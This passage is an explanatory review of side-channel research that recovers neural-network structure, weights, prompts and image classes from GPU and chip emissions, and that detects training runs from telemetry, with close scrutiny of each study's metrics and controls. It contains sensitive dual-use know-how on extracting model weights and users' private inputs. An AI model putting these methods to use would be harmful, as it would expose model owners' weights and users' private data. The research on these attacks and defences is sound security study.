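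Data from real, large jobs could answer some of these questions. A 2026 forum post, *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, points out that the leading AI companies that run such jobs probably won't publish the labels, and that independent researchers, who will, can't run jobs that large. It proposes starting with public computing centres, such as the Swiss one whose Alps system has more than 10,000 GPUs and was used to develop the open model Apertus.

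### How often an alarm would be right

Accuracy on a test set doesn't reveal how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how common training is among the jobs a monitor sees. Take a hypothetical detector that catches 99% of training runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of other workloads. If one workload in 1,000 is a training run, 100,000 workloads would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
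|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other work | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All workloads | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, would be correct. The detector makes few mistakes on any one type of job, but other work is so common that wrongly flagging 1% of it produces about ten times as many false alarms as correct ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in their performance.

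Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier detected 98.9% of training and raised false alarms on 3.06% of other work. In their data, where well over half the runs were training, 97.4% of its alarms were correct. If only one in 1,000 workloads were training, about 3% of its alarms would be correct at the same rates.

For half its alarms to be right, the hypothetical detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The H200 data include only 420 recordings of work other than training, which is too few to establish a rate that low. Even with no false alarms in 420 independent recordings, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten recordings of the same job aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

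A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, about 91% of the workloads that both checks flagged would be training. Checking the same trace again wouldn't provide that independence, because an unusual job that misled the decoder once would probably mislead it again. Both the H200 and telemetry detectors also missed some training runs that were deliberately disguised.

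### Labelling the contents of memory

Other researchers have tried to label what a GPU's memory holds while it runs a language model, which they call structural interpretability. They want an outside monitor to be able to locate important objects, such as the weights, the model's output scores, or the cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens, without knowing the model's design in advance.

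They collected data by adding instructions to the programs running on the GPU so that these programs recorded their own memory operations, not by measuring emissions. For each page of memory (a 4-kilobyte block), the method keeps approximate counts of features such as reads and writes, because exact counts would take up too much of the memory under study.

The researchers generated about 1,000 inference runs with different model designs, sizes and settings. They could obtain the true contents of each page from these runs, and trained a small neural network to predict those contents from the counts. The network correctly labelled 95% of pages in runs not used in training. Random guessing would score about 7%, and labelling every page as the most common object would score about 33%.

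The 33% baseline is the more useful comparison because it shows how unevenly objects fill the memory, with a single type occupying about a third of the pages. The network could therefore score 95% overall and still miss a small object entirely. If the monitor needs to find the output scores, which take up much less space than the weights, separate accuracy figures for each type would be more informative.

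A correct map would show where the weights are, but not their values or what the model does with them. The 95% figure also doesn't measure how well anyone could draw such a map from emissions, because the inserted instructions record the address of each memory operation, while a power probe measures only the current of the whole card.

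## Recovering a network's layers and weights

Unlike a workload label, a claim about layers or weights concerns one particular network. In principle it is easy to check, because the experimenter has that network's definition and weights. Scoring it takes more care, because an accuracy of 97% may be the share of moments in a recording, settings within a layer, or whole networks that were identified correctly. The same recovery can score very well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

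### The sequence of layers

A GPU runs a network one operation at a time. One common operation is the convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. Many cores share the work of each operation, and all must finish before the next starts. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor next to a GPU's power cable and saw the signal drop sharply between operations. The sensor took 47,000 samples a second, far too few to show single multiplications. The signal varied with the type of operation and the size of the data, but not with the data's values.

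Their decoder, itself a neural network, labels each sample with an operation, using the samples before and after it as context. The ground truth came from a profiler, a tool in the machine-learning software that logs when each GPU operation runs. The profiler and the sensor had separate clocks, so the researchers began each recording with a burst of heavy work, which made a spike they could use to align the two records. Any remaining misalignment would mislabel samples near the boundaries between operations, which matters most for the shortest operations.

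After training on 500 networks, the decoder correctly labelled 96.8% of the samples from separate test networks running on an NVIDIA Titan V. Convolutions take the longest, so they account for about 75% of the samples, and a decoder that labelled every sample "convolution" would also be right about 75% of the time. Activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps that follow most layers, make up 32% of the operations in the test networks but only about 9% of the samples. The decoder recognised 97% of the samples from ReLU, the most common of these functions, but only 56% of those from tanh and 51% of those from sigmoid.

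Maia and colleagues recovered the full sequence of operations exactly for 40 of 64 networks. They scored each reconstruction by counting the operations that one would have to add, remove or relabel to correct it, then dividing by the number of operations in the true network. The average over all 64 was 0.118. Since the 40 exact reconstructions score zero, the average for the other 24 is about 0.31, or 31 corrections for every 100 operations.

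### How layer sizes correct one another

A convolution layer also has settings, or hyperparameters, which include the sizes of its input, output and kernel, the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and the padding (how many blank pixels surround the image). Separate decoders estimated each setting and were right 96% to 97% of the time across 1,804 convolution layers. But small error rates add up over a whole network. If five settings were each right 97% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right in 86% of layers, and a 20-layer network would be entirely right only about 5% of the time.

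Fortunately the settings constrain one another. Each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input, and in an ordinary convolution layer the sizes obey

output = (input + 2 × padding − kernel) / stride + 1,

rounded down if necessary. Suppose the decoders estimate an input of 32, a kernel of 3, padding of 1, a stride of 1 and an output of 31, followed by a layer with an input of 32. No network can have these settings, since the formula gives an output of 32. The smallest repair is to change 31 to 32. Maia and colleagues do this for all layers at once, with a program that searches for whole numbers that obey every rule and stay as close as possible to the original estimates.

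The result is always a valid network, but it may not be the right one. A kernel of 5 with padding of 2 also turns an input of 32 into an output of 32. If the decoders mistake one combination for the other, the sizes agree and the program doesn't correct the mistake. The signal might still distinguish the two combinations, because a kernel of 5 needs 25 multiplications at each position instead of the 9 for a kernel of 3. The repair also removes contradictions between estimates that would have shown something was wrong, so the network always looks plausible. It would help if researchers reported how much the program changed the estimates.

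Some of the rules are conventions rather than mathematical requirements. The program assumes kernel sizes are odd. An earlier clean-up step merges neighbouring operations of the same type and deletes pooling (an operation that shrinks an image) if it comes before an activation function. If a network broke these conventions, its reconstruction would be wrong and would contain no sign of the error.

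### Different networks that look alike

The signal shows which operations ran, but not where each one got its input, so two networks that run the same operations in the same order can look alike even if they are wired differently. Maia and colleagues assume that each operation feeds the next, and say that their method can't handle complicated branching. To test this, they inserted operations whose results the network never used. The decoder labelled the extra operations correctly, but the reconstructed network was wrong because it included them as part of the computation.

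Networks can also differ in ways that leave no trace during inference. For example, dropout switches off random neurons during training, but a network trained with it runs the same operations during inference as one trained without it.

Maia and colleagues also trained seven of their reconstructions from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and compared their accuracy with that of the original networks. On the Titan V, six of the seven came within one percentage point. But five of the original networks, with quite different structures, were within two points of one another, so a reconstruction could resemble the wrong network and still score well. The seventh reconstruction, of a network called AlexNet, scored 85.3% against the original's 81.7%. Accuracy is a poor test of structure whether that gap came from a difference in structure or from training alone.

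They also designed inputs to fool each reconstruction and counted how often the same inputs fooled the original. This test has a similar weakness, because a network with a different structure from the original can score higher than one with the same structure. Inputs designed on ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16 network 86.6% of the time, while inputs designed on a second VGG-16 fooled it 74.3% of the time. The exact comparison of operation sequences is much better evidence.

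That evidence also depends on the hardware. A decoder trained on one GTX 1080 still labelled 94.5% of samples from another GTX 1080 correctly. When the researchers left one of six GPU models out of training and tested on it, accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 93.9%, and was lowest for the oldest design.

Researchers have also applied structure recovery to TPUs, which are chips built specifically for neural networks. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a proposal for protecting small TPUs from side-channel attacks, cites TPUXtract, a 2025 framework by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues for extracting hyperparameters. This work raises the same questions about whether a score counts settings, layers or whole networks, and whether a size check can expose the remaining errors.

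### Predicting the signal from a guessed weight

Researchers can't catch a wrong weight by checking it against its neighbours, as they can with a wrong layer size, because almost any number is a valid weight. They instead test each possible value against the signal, using a method called correlation analysis.

Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by an unknown weight. The analyst picks a candidate value for the weight, computes the product for each input, and uses a leakage model to predict which products should give a stronger signal. The analyst then calculates the correlation between these predictions and the recorded signal. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The analyst repeats this for every candidate and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

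It is a real test, since a wrong candidate makes predictions that can fail. But it can only choose among the candidates on the list, and only if the leakage model predicts different signals for them. Suppose the signal follows the Hamming weight of the result, the inputs are 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the candidates are 3 and 6. The table gives each result, with its Hamming weight in brackets:

| Input | 3 × input | 6 × input | 3 × input + 1 | 6 × input + 1 |
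|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 (2) | 18 (2) | 10 (2) | 19 (3) |
| 5 | 15 (4) | 30 (4) | 16 (1) | 31 (5) |
| 6 | 18 (2) | 36 (2) | 19 (3) | 37 (3) |
| 7 | 21 (3) | 42 (3) | 22 (3) | 43 (4) |

Both candidates predict the same series, 2, 4, 2, 3, so they correlate equally with the signal. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place left and adds a zero at the end, which leaves the number of ones unchanged. A weight of 12 would also give this series. Further measurements can partly make up for the information lost in a single Hamming weight, but this tie remains however many traces the analyst records.

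Adding 1 to every product lets an analyst tell a weight of 3 from a weight of 6. The predictions become 2, 1, 3, 3 for a weight of 3 and 3, 5, 3, 4 for a weight of 6. If the true weight is 3 and there is no noise, candidate 3 has a correlation of 1 and candidate 6 has a correlation of −0.64. Real chips often do something similar by adding each product to a running total. An analyst who knows the total so far can predict the new one, and doubling the weight no longer just doubles that new total.

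### From microcontrollers to tensor cores

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used power and electromagnetic signals to reverse engineer a neural network, the first time this had been done as far as they knew. They worked with two microcontrollers, which are small processors found in household devices and carry out operations one after another. The networks had at most three hidden layers of five or six neurons each.

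The weights were floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the mantissa. The researchers tried candidates up to 5 in steps of 0.01 and recovered the three parts separately. In one case, the recovered mantissa was plainly wrong when compared digit by digit, but combined with the sign and exponent it gave 0.890625 for a true weight of 0.89. An error of less than a thousandth may be good enough for a weight, even though a single wrong bit would make a cryptographic key useless.

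Batina and colleagues knew the true weights and plotted the correlation for each true weight they examined against the correlations for all the other candidates. The plots cover individual weights, such as 2.43 and 2.453, so they show that the method works on those examples but not how often it fails across a network.

Their test for layer boundaries doesn't require access to the true structure. All layers of such a network look similar in the trace, so it is hard to see where one ends and the next begins. The researchers therefore analysed a neuron twice, first assuming that it belonged to the current layer and then that it belonged to the next. These assumptions imply different inputs to the neuron, and the wrong one gives a lower correlation. This lets the researchers detect a mistake about structure from the signal, which isn't possible when a size-repair program turns one valid network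 into another.

Weights are harder to recover from GPUs, which do many multiplications at once. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extracted weights from two small NVIDIA computers of the type used in cameras and robots. Both ran a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of weights. The researchers assumed they knew the network's structure, and they set its weights to known random values so they could check what they recovered. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 weights and biases (constants that a neuron adds to its sum) from the first two layers, each stored in 16 bits. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer, each stored in 8 bits.

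Each result's score was the rank of the true weight when all candidates were sorted by correlation, with rank 0 meaning that the true weight came first. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 candidates, so the true one is very unlikely to come first by luck. Some weights needed up to 20 million traces.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) moved on to tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply small matrices in one instruction and perform most of the computation in large language models. In their experiment, one instruction produced 16 results that depended on the same weight but on different inputs. They added up the predicted bit flips for all 16, whereas earlier work had modelled one thread of the computation at a time. They recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a network with two convolution layers, after setting some inputs to zero so that only one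 unknown weight affected each result.

*Kraken* gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and says *BarraCUDA* needed millions. But *BarraCUDA* reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights, so the improvement may be smaller than this suggests, although the newer experiment also dealt with a faster clock and more parallel work. *Kraken* also warns that the correlation for the first weight in a kernel may be unreliable and recommends analysing the first two weights together. The doubling problem may partly explain the unreliability, since the running total is zero before the first product.

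The same paper includes an experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers recorded emissions from an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, with an antenna one metre away behind glass. They assumed they already knew seven weights in a group and searched 5,106 candidates for the eighth. In three such tests, the true weight ranked 0, 4 and 11.

A random ranking would place the correct value among the top 12 of 5,106 candidates only about once in 425 attempts. Three such results are strong evidence that the signal depends on the weights, unless the researchers, who call them examples, picked them from many attempts. However, the method recovered the correct value for only one of the three weights.

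| Study | Hardware | What it recovered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Microcontrollers | Small networks, layer by layer | About 0.01 |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters, under 1% of the network | Exact 16-bit values |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters, under 0.1% of the network | Exact 8-bit values |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, tensor cores | 288 weights, all of the first layer | Exact 8-bit values |
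| *Kraken* | RTX 4090, from one metre | 1 of 3 weights, with seven neighbours given | Exact 16-bit value |

Calculating a rank requires knowing the true weight. An outside observer sees only the correlations, and would have reported a wrong value in the second and third Llama tests without noticing. A narrow gap between the best and second-best candidates would be one reason for doubt. Another would be a sudden drop in correlation along a kernel. The prediction for each weight uses a running total that depends on the weights before it, so one wrong value should make the later predictions worse. The Llama tests excluded this type of error by supplying the neighbouring weights.

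### What makes a copy a good copy

A researcher who has the original network must still decide how to compare the recovered copy with it. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024) uses three standards from a 2020 paper by Jagielski and colleagues. Fidelity is how often the copy agrees with the original, accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer to the task, and functional equivalence means that the two give the same output for every possible input.

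Two networks that are each right 90% of the time may agree on as few as 80% of inputs, if they make their mistakes on different inputs. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee high fidelity. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it, so a copy that agrees with the original on every test photograph might disagree on a drawing. Because nobody can try every input to a large network, researchers often settle for a weaker version of functional equivalence, which requires the outputs to differ only slightly on all but a small share of inputs.

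Functionally equivalent networks can have different weights. ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b) from inputs a and b, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. Doubling the first two weights and halving the third gives a neuron that computes ReLU(4a − 2b) and a next layer that multiplies by 1.5. For a = 2 and b = 1, the first version gives 3 × 3 = 9 and the second gives 6 × 1.5 = 9. For a = 1 and b = 3, both give 0. The two versions agree for all inputs, and any positive factor would work in place of 2.

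If we compared weights, all three would count as errors, even in a copy that computes exactly the right function. Coqueret and colleagues make use of the fact that different weights can compute the same function. They use a microcontroller's emissions to find inputs at which a neuron's sum is exactly zero, the point where ReLU switches on. Each such input gives one equation for the neuron's weights. Enough equations determine the weights up to a common factor, and later layers can compensate for the size of that factor. Its sign matters, because with the wrong sign the neuron would be on when it should be off.

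Small errors in the weights can also change the output. The error in the microcontroller example was 0.000625. In a neuron with 784 inputs, all equal to 1, errors of that size would add up to 0.49 if they all had the same sign, or typically to about 0.02 if their signs were random. Either total could reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores, or switch off a ReLU neuron whose sum was just above zero, which would alter the values passed to later layers. A copy whose weights are all correct to three decimal places can therefore sometimes give different answers from the original.

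For this reason it's better to report fidelity than to assume it from the precision of the weights. Coqueret and colleagues measured a fidelity of 93.2% for a network of 1.7 million parameters and 88.4% for a shortened version of MobileNet, an image-recognition network for small devices. At 93.2%, the copy and the original disagreed on 68 inputs in every 1,000. On those inputs, an explanation based on the copy would be explaining an answer that the original never gave. Even if the copy were perfect, someone would still have to explain how it reaches its answers.

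### Tests for whether anything leaks

Before trying to recover a weight, researchers often check whether the signal depends on it. The standard method, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), compares two groups of traces. In one version, the chip uses the same weight for every trace in the first group and a random weight for each trace in the second, while everything else stays the same. At each moment in the traces, researchers divide the difference between the group averages by its standard error. If the result, t, is above 4.5 or below −4.5, they treat that moment as a possible leak.

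When the true averages are equal, a test exceeds the threshold by chance only about 6.8 times in a million. But the traces from the Jetson Nano had 400,000 samples each, so testing every sample should produce about three false alarms even if nothing leaked. A single peak above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless it appears again in new recordings.

A real difference between two groups of measurements can also come from something other than the weight. In *BarraCUDA*, changing a weight on the Jetson Nano required restarting part of the GPU's software environment. The fixed-weight runs didn't require this restart, so the two groups may have differed in more than the weight. *BarraCUDA* checked a few weights with correlation analysis and confirmed the leaks. This test is stronger because the restart might separate the groups, but there is no obvious reason its effects would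 follow the bit flips predicted for one particular value.

TVLA can also miss leaks, because it compares only averages. For example, if a signal always measures 10 in one group and is equally likely to measure 8 or 12 in the other, the averages are the same and the test finds nothing, although the groups are easy to tell apart. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) propose using the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of measurements. They set its threshold to give the same nominal rate of false alarms as TVLA.

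Mikulec and colleagues tried both TVLA and the new test on a small network that shuffles the order of its multiplications to hide them, varying an input rather than a weight. The new test found leaks at moments where TVLA did not. To check whether these leaks were useful, they ran correlation analysis at two of those moments and recovered the exponent byte of one weight, which gives its approximate size but not its exact value. This makes the result more convincing, because a more sensitive test might only be detecting harmless differences between the groups of measurements.

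A chip passes such a test when the test, with a particular probe and number of traces, does not find enough evidence of a leak. A failure shows that the signal depends on whatever the experimenter varied, but not that anyone could recover its value. In *Kraken*, TVLA detected changes to a single weight in Llama with 300,000 traces, but two of the three attempts to recover a weight's value did not succeed even with 2 million traces and seven known neighbours.

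### The distance to large models

Nobody has extracted a complete billion-parameter model from its emissions. The largest complete network in these studies had 1.7 million parameters and ran on a microcontroller. None of the studies recovered more than 9,564 parameters from a network running on a GPU.

Computing time is one obstacle. After aligning the traces, the *BarraCUDA* researchers needed about six minutes to recover each 16-bit weight. At that rate, recovering 9,564 weights one after another would take 40 days, and a billion would take over 11,000 years. Many machines can share the work, so computing time alone doesn't make recovery impossible. The researchers think a well-funded company or state could extract their entire image network.

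Language models pose a further problem that more machines may not solve. In Llama, each result that reaches the GPU's registers depends on eight weights. Without knowing the other seven, an analyst might have to consider up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, to find one weight. For the image networks, setting the other inputs to zero simplified the problem, but an analyst can't freely choose the inputs to a language model's first layer, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. *Kraken* concludes that attacks on language models will have to target the individual multiplications inside the tensor cores, and that its long-distance method is not yet practical.

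Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA. The private weights of such a model may be recoverable sooner than those of a fully private one, because an observer would need only the few that differ from the public version. The Llama experiment didn't attempt this, since it targeted the model's ordinary weight matrices. An observer could also test the method on the public weights before trusting the values it gives for the private ones.

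## Text and images reconstructed from a model's emissions

A decoder that reconstructs a prompt or a photograph may have only one recording to work from, unlike one that recovers weights. The experimenter can check the reconstruction against the chosen input or the logged output, but it is harder to tell how much of a correct reconstruction came from the recording. Because "you" often follows "thank", a decoder trained on English can get such words right without using the recording.

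### Words from a Raspberry Pi

For each token a language model writes, the model's layers compute a list of numbers called the hidden state. A final step multiplies this list by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the electromagnetic signal of this final step while Llama 3.2 1B ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

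The researchers prompted the model to output "hello" followed by one of 50 keywords, such as "cancer" or "depression", so they knew the correct keyword for every recording. They made 2,415 recordings per keyword, used 70% of them for training, and held back 15% for the final test.

Their first decoder chose among the 50 keywords and was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. This is good evidence of a real signal, because the keywords were equally common and the rest of the prompt never changed, so the decoder could not have inferred the keyword from context. Hiding a single patch of the signal from the middle of the multiplication could reduce accuracy to almost zero, while hiding patches at the beginning or end made little difference. This suggests that the decoder was not relying on a slow drift in temperature, which would probably have affected the whole recording.

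However, this decoder can only output one of its 50 keywords, and it did so even when the researchers gave it recordings of other words. For unfamiliar medical words, its confidence was often about as high as for the keywords, so a user could see a wrong answer reported with high confidence.

A second decoder estimates the hidden state itself. Multiplying the estimate by the model's published weights ranks all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, and the true word came first in 94.3% of recordings. However, the decoder had only 50 different targets to learn, because with a fixed prompt each keyword always produces the same hidden state. Identifying one token in 128,256 takes about 17 bits of information, but telling 50 targets apart takes at most log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, so the other 11 or so bits came from the training data.

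Words outside the training data are a better test of the claim that the decoder covers the whole vocabulary. The researchers left 25 words out of training, and the best version of the decoder ranked the true word among the top 100 tokens in 67% of recordings, with a median rank of 54. It never ranked the true word in the top five (0.0% of recordings), possibly because the 50 training words took most of the top places.

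For the unseen word "clinic", another version of the decoder favoured related words such as "doctor" and "patient", and Alhalawani and colleagues conclude that it had recovered the general meaning. They may be right, but a decoder trained on health words might rank "clinic" highly whatever recording it received. Comparing how "clinic" ranks on its own recordings and on recordings of other unseen words would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

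Finally, the researchers trained a language model on 2.55 million prompts and their hidden states, then used the model to reconstruct prompts from the estimated hidden states. The reconstructed prompts had an average similarity of 0.82 to the real ones (identical texts score 1) and contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. The model produced "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words." when the real keyword was "coping", and the same sentence with "sleep" as the keyword when the real one was "sadness".

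The example prompts in the paper all use the same sentence and differ only in the keyword, so that sentence with a random keyword would probably also score well on similarity. The keyword score is therefore much stronger evidence.

### The class of an image

In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) attempted to classify images, a more modest goal than rebuilding them. Their method, ScaAR, predicts which of ten classes an image belongs to, such as "dog". They ran image-recognition networks on an FPGA and an older Raspberry Pi, and made one recording per image. They had 10,000 recordings for each of the standard sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and kept a tenth for testing.

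The decoder's accuracy can be measured against the image's real class or the class the network chose. The table compares both accuracies with the network's own.

| Network and images | Network's own accuracy | Decoder, real class | Decoder, network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 54.3% | 54.7% | 41.0% |
| Three-layer CNN, MNIST | 98.8% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| ResNet18, MNIST | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
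| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 89.4% | 92.7% |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 (Raspberry Pi) | 72.4% | 96.3% | not given |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the traces reveal more about the network's output than about the image's true label, since the last column is sometimes higher. But when ResNet18 classifies CIFAR-10 images, the two differ for only about 6% of them, so a decoder that recovers either one will score well on both. Scoring the decoder only on misclassified images, which are also the interesting cases for anyone trying to explain a model, would show which one it recovers.

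The last row is odd because the decoder recognised photographs from emissions more accurately than the network did from the photographs themselves, at least if the listed accuracy applies to the version on the Raspberry Pi. This is possible, since early layers process details that later layers discard. But the decoder learned from only about 9,000 recordings, and an accidental difference between the classes, such as the order of recording, could also raise its score.

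As a control, the researchers replaced the trained three-layer network on the FPGA with an untrained one, and the decoder could no longer predict the class of MNIST images. It should have kept working if it had been detecting the transfer of the image to the chip. In a separate check, they remounted the equipment and recorded again, and a decoder that had been 84.4% accurate still scored 80.0%. They do not describe either check for the Raspberry Pi.

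They also tested a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5 and found a statistically detectable difference between the signals for two tokens, "H" and "Sad". They did not try to reconstruct text from the signals.

### Text from the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices depend on the text, so a record of which experts ran carries information about the words. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, tested how much of the text they could recover from such a record. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers that sends each token to 4 of 32 experts in every layer.

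Four experts out of 32 can be chosen in 35,960 ways, so the routing carries at most 15.1 bits per layer and 363 bits over all 24 layers. The router uses some combinations more than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the total is no more than 206 bits. Specifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes 17.6 bits, so the routing has more than enough capacity to identify the token. But much of the information is about context or is repeated between layers, so only an experiment could show whether the routing identifies the token.

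The decoders were trained on 100 million tokens of web text and tested on 10 million others. A decoder that saw the routing of one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens correctly. A second decoder, which saw the routing for a full 32-token passage, identified 91.2% correctly.

The researchers logged the true routing in software and took no physical measurements, so these figures don't include any error in reading the routing from a chip. Each token involves 96 expert choices. If an instrument identified each choice correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 96 right for about 38% of tokens.

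The decoder doesn't need a perfect record. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced a share of the selections with random experts, accuracy fell but some of the text remained recoverable. Real measurement errors would probably be less random. An instrument might regularly misidentify one expert as another that draws a similar amount of power, which would produce the same errors for the same words.

The passage decoder's 28-point advantage could come from two sources. The routing of later tokens depends on earlier ones, so neighbouring positions contain evidence about a word. But the decoder has also learned which words tend to occur together, and would use that even if the neighbours' routing added no new information. The published scores don't separate these two effects.

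### A sharper picture is not always a truer one

Images and sound raise the same problem. Meyers's doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (2026), describes experiments that rebuilt a network's inputs from voltage changes, measured by sensors on the same FPGA as the network. The researchers scored the rebuilt images by counting how often a classifier recognised the right class.

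For handwritten digits, the classifier recognised 96.4% of the rebuilt images, against 98.7% of the originals. But a decoder that learned only which digit was present, and then drew a typical example, could score just as well. A high recognition rate is therefore evidence that the rebuilt images show the right digit, but not that they reproduce the user's handwriting. The thesis also compares each rebuilt image with its original, using a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. The digits averaged 0.62. For pictures of clothing, recognition was at most 65% and similarity was 0.38.

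Liu and colleagues found this method hard to reproduce on anything more complicated than handwritten digits. They attribute this to mode collapse, in which an image generator keeps producing the same few pictures whatever its input. The thesis describes a generator trained mainly to match the original's pixels. When the trace fits several possible images, such a generator tends to produce a blurred one, because an average of them gives the smallest expected error. The viewer can at least tell from the blur that the trace did not fully determine the image.

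The experiments on speech added a step that can remove this warning. The decoder rebuilt one-second clips of 35 different words as spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies present at each moment. A diffusion model, which generates detail by gradually removing noise, then refined each spectrogram. It received the first reconstruction but not the voltage trace, so any clarity it added came from what it had learned about speech.

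Recognition rose in all four comparisons, by 3.0 to 6.8 percentage points. The error against the original fell in three of them, though in one case hardly at all. In the fourth, which used unaveraged traces from the larger FPGA, recognition rose from 55.9% to 62.7% but the error grew by 15%, so by that measure the words became less like what the speaker said. Structural similarity to the original improved slightly, so the two measures disagree. The researchers also trained both stages together, which may have changed the first reconstruction.

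Meyers also reports a test in which the researchers left five of the 35 words out of training, then tested on all 35, and repeated this seven times. Average recognition was 74.4%. The thesis doesn't give separate scores for the trained and left-out words. If the trained words kept their usual score of about 81% and each word was left out once, the score for left-out words would be roughly 35%, less than half the score for trained words. Guessing would give 2.9%, so the traces do carry information about words the decoder wasn't trained on.

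### How much the trace adds

The contribution of the trace can be measured directly by asking how much better the decoder predicts the true text with it than without it. Cross-entropy is a suitable score. For each true token, take −log₂ of the probability that the decoder gave it, then average over the text. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. The gain is then

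gain = cross-entropy(text | context) − cross-entropy(text | context, trace)

where context means everything the decoder could know without the trace, including the type of text and the words around the one in question.

Suppose the true text is "The appointment with Dr Abara is at 4:35". The table gives made-up probabilities for three of its tokens:

| Token | Context alone | Bits | Context and trace | Bits | Gain |
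|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Abara | 1/4,096 | 12 | 1/16 | 4 | 8 |
| 35 | 1/64 | 6 | 1/8 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 20 | | 8 | 12 |

The trace reduces the total by 12 bits, or 4 per token. If it had contained no information, both totals would be 20 and the gain would be zero. Even then, a good language model might have written "The appointment with Dr Smith is at 4:30", which reads well and gets most of the words right. The gain can also be negative. If a misleading trace reduced the probability of "35" from 1/64 to 1/1,024, that token would take 10 bits instead of 6.

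The predictions made with and without the trace have to come from equally good decoders. If the decoder without the trace models English less well, part of the apparent gain will come from that difference. A fair comparison would be to train the same decoder twice on the same texts, once with the matching traces and once with the traces shuffled. A weak decoder can also miss information in the trace, so a gain of zero doesn't prove that the trace contains none.

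For the 50 keywords on the Raspberry Pi, the published accuracy is enough to estimate how much information the trace supplies. Context alone leaves 5.64 bits of uncertainty about the keyword. By Fano's inequality, a decoder that is right 97.2% of the time leaves at most 0.34 bits, so the trace must supply at least 5.3 bits. The same calculation isn't possible for the 91.2% accuracy from expert selections, because Nuriyev and Kulp don't report how accurate a decoder would be using only the text's regularities.

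### Why names and numbers fail first

Most of the 12 bits in the example come from the name and the number. Context makes "with" fairly likely, so a decoder can often guess it correctly, but context gives almost no information about whether the doctor is called Abara or the appointment is at 4:35 rather than 4:50. When the trace is too weak to determine these details, a decoder trained on language will fill in a common name or a round number, and nothing in the sentence will look wrong.

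An average over all tokens can hide this, because common words make up most of any text. At 91.2% accuracy, a 32-token passage contains 2.8 errors on average. If those errors fall on a name, a dose and a date, the passage may still read fluently but get its key facts wrong. Nuriyev and Kulp plot accuracy against token frequency, and separate scores for names and numbers would be a natural addition.

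The decoder has seen fewer examples of rare tokens, so it has had less chance to learn their signal. Poor results on them therefore don't by themselves prove that it was guessing the other tokens. A negative control can separate these two explanations.

### Decoding the wrong trace

The simplest control is to give a trained decoder the trace from a different prompt. If the trace determines the output, the decoder should produce that other prompt. Shuffling the traces among all the test prompts repeats this test across the whole set, and measures the score a decoder can reach without a matching trace.

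Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related control in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*. They studied models that compress the earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers called the recurrent state. They gave each synthetic user one of four private conditions and one of four secret words, then recorded the power draw of an FPGA while it ran part of the model's calculation on that state. For the control, they kept the order of operations but replaced the private state with a public one.

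The control exposed a possible second leak in the first version of the experiment. Guessing should identify about 16 of 64 secret words, but the decoder identified 25 from the control recordings. The control still used other numbers computed from the private conversation, and the private state could still reach one part of the circuit. The researchers removed both in a second version, with different test users:

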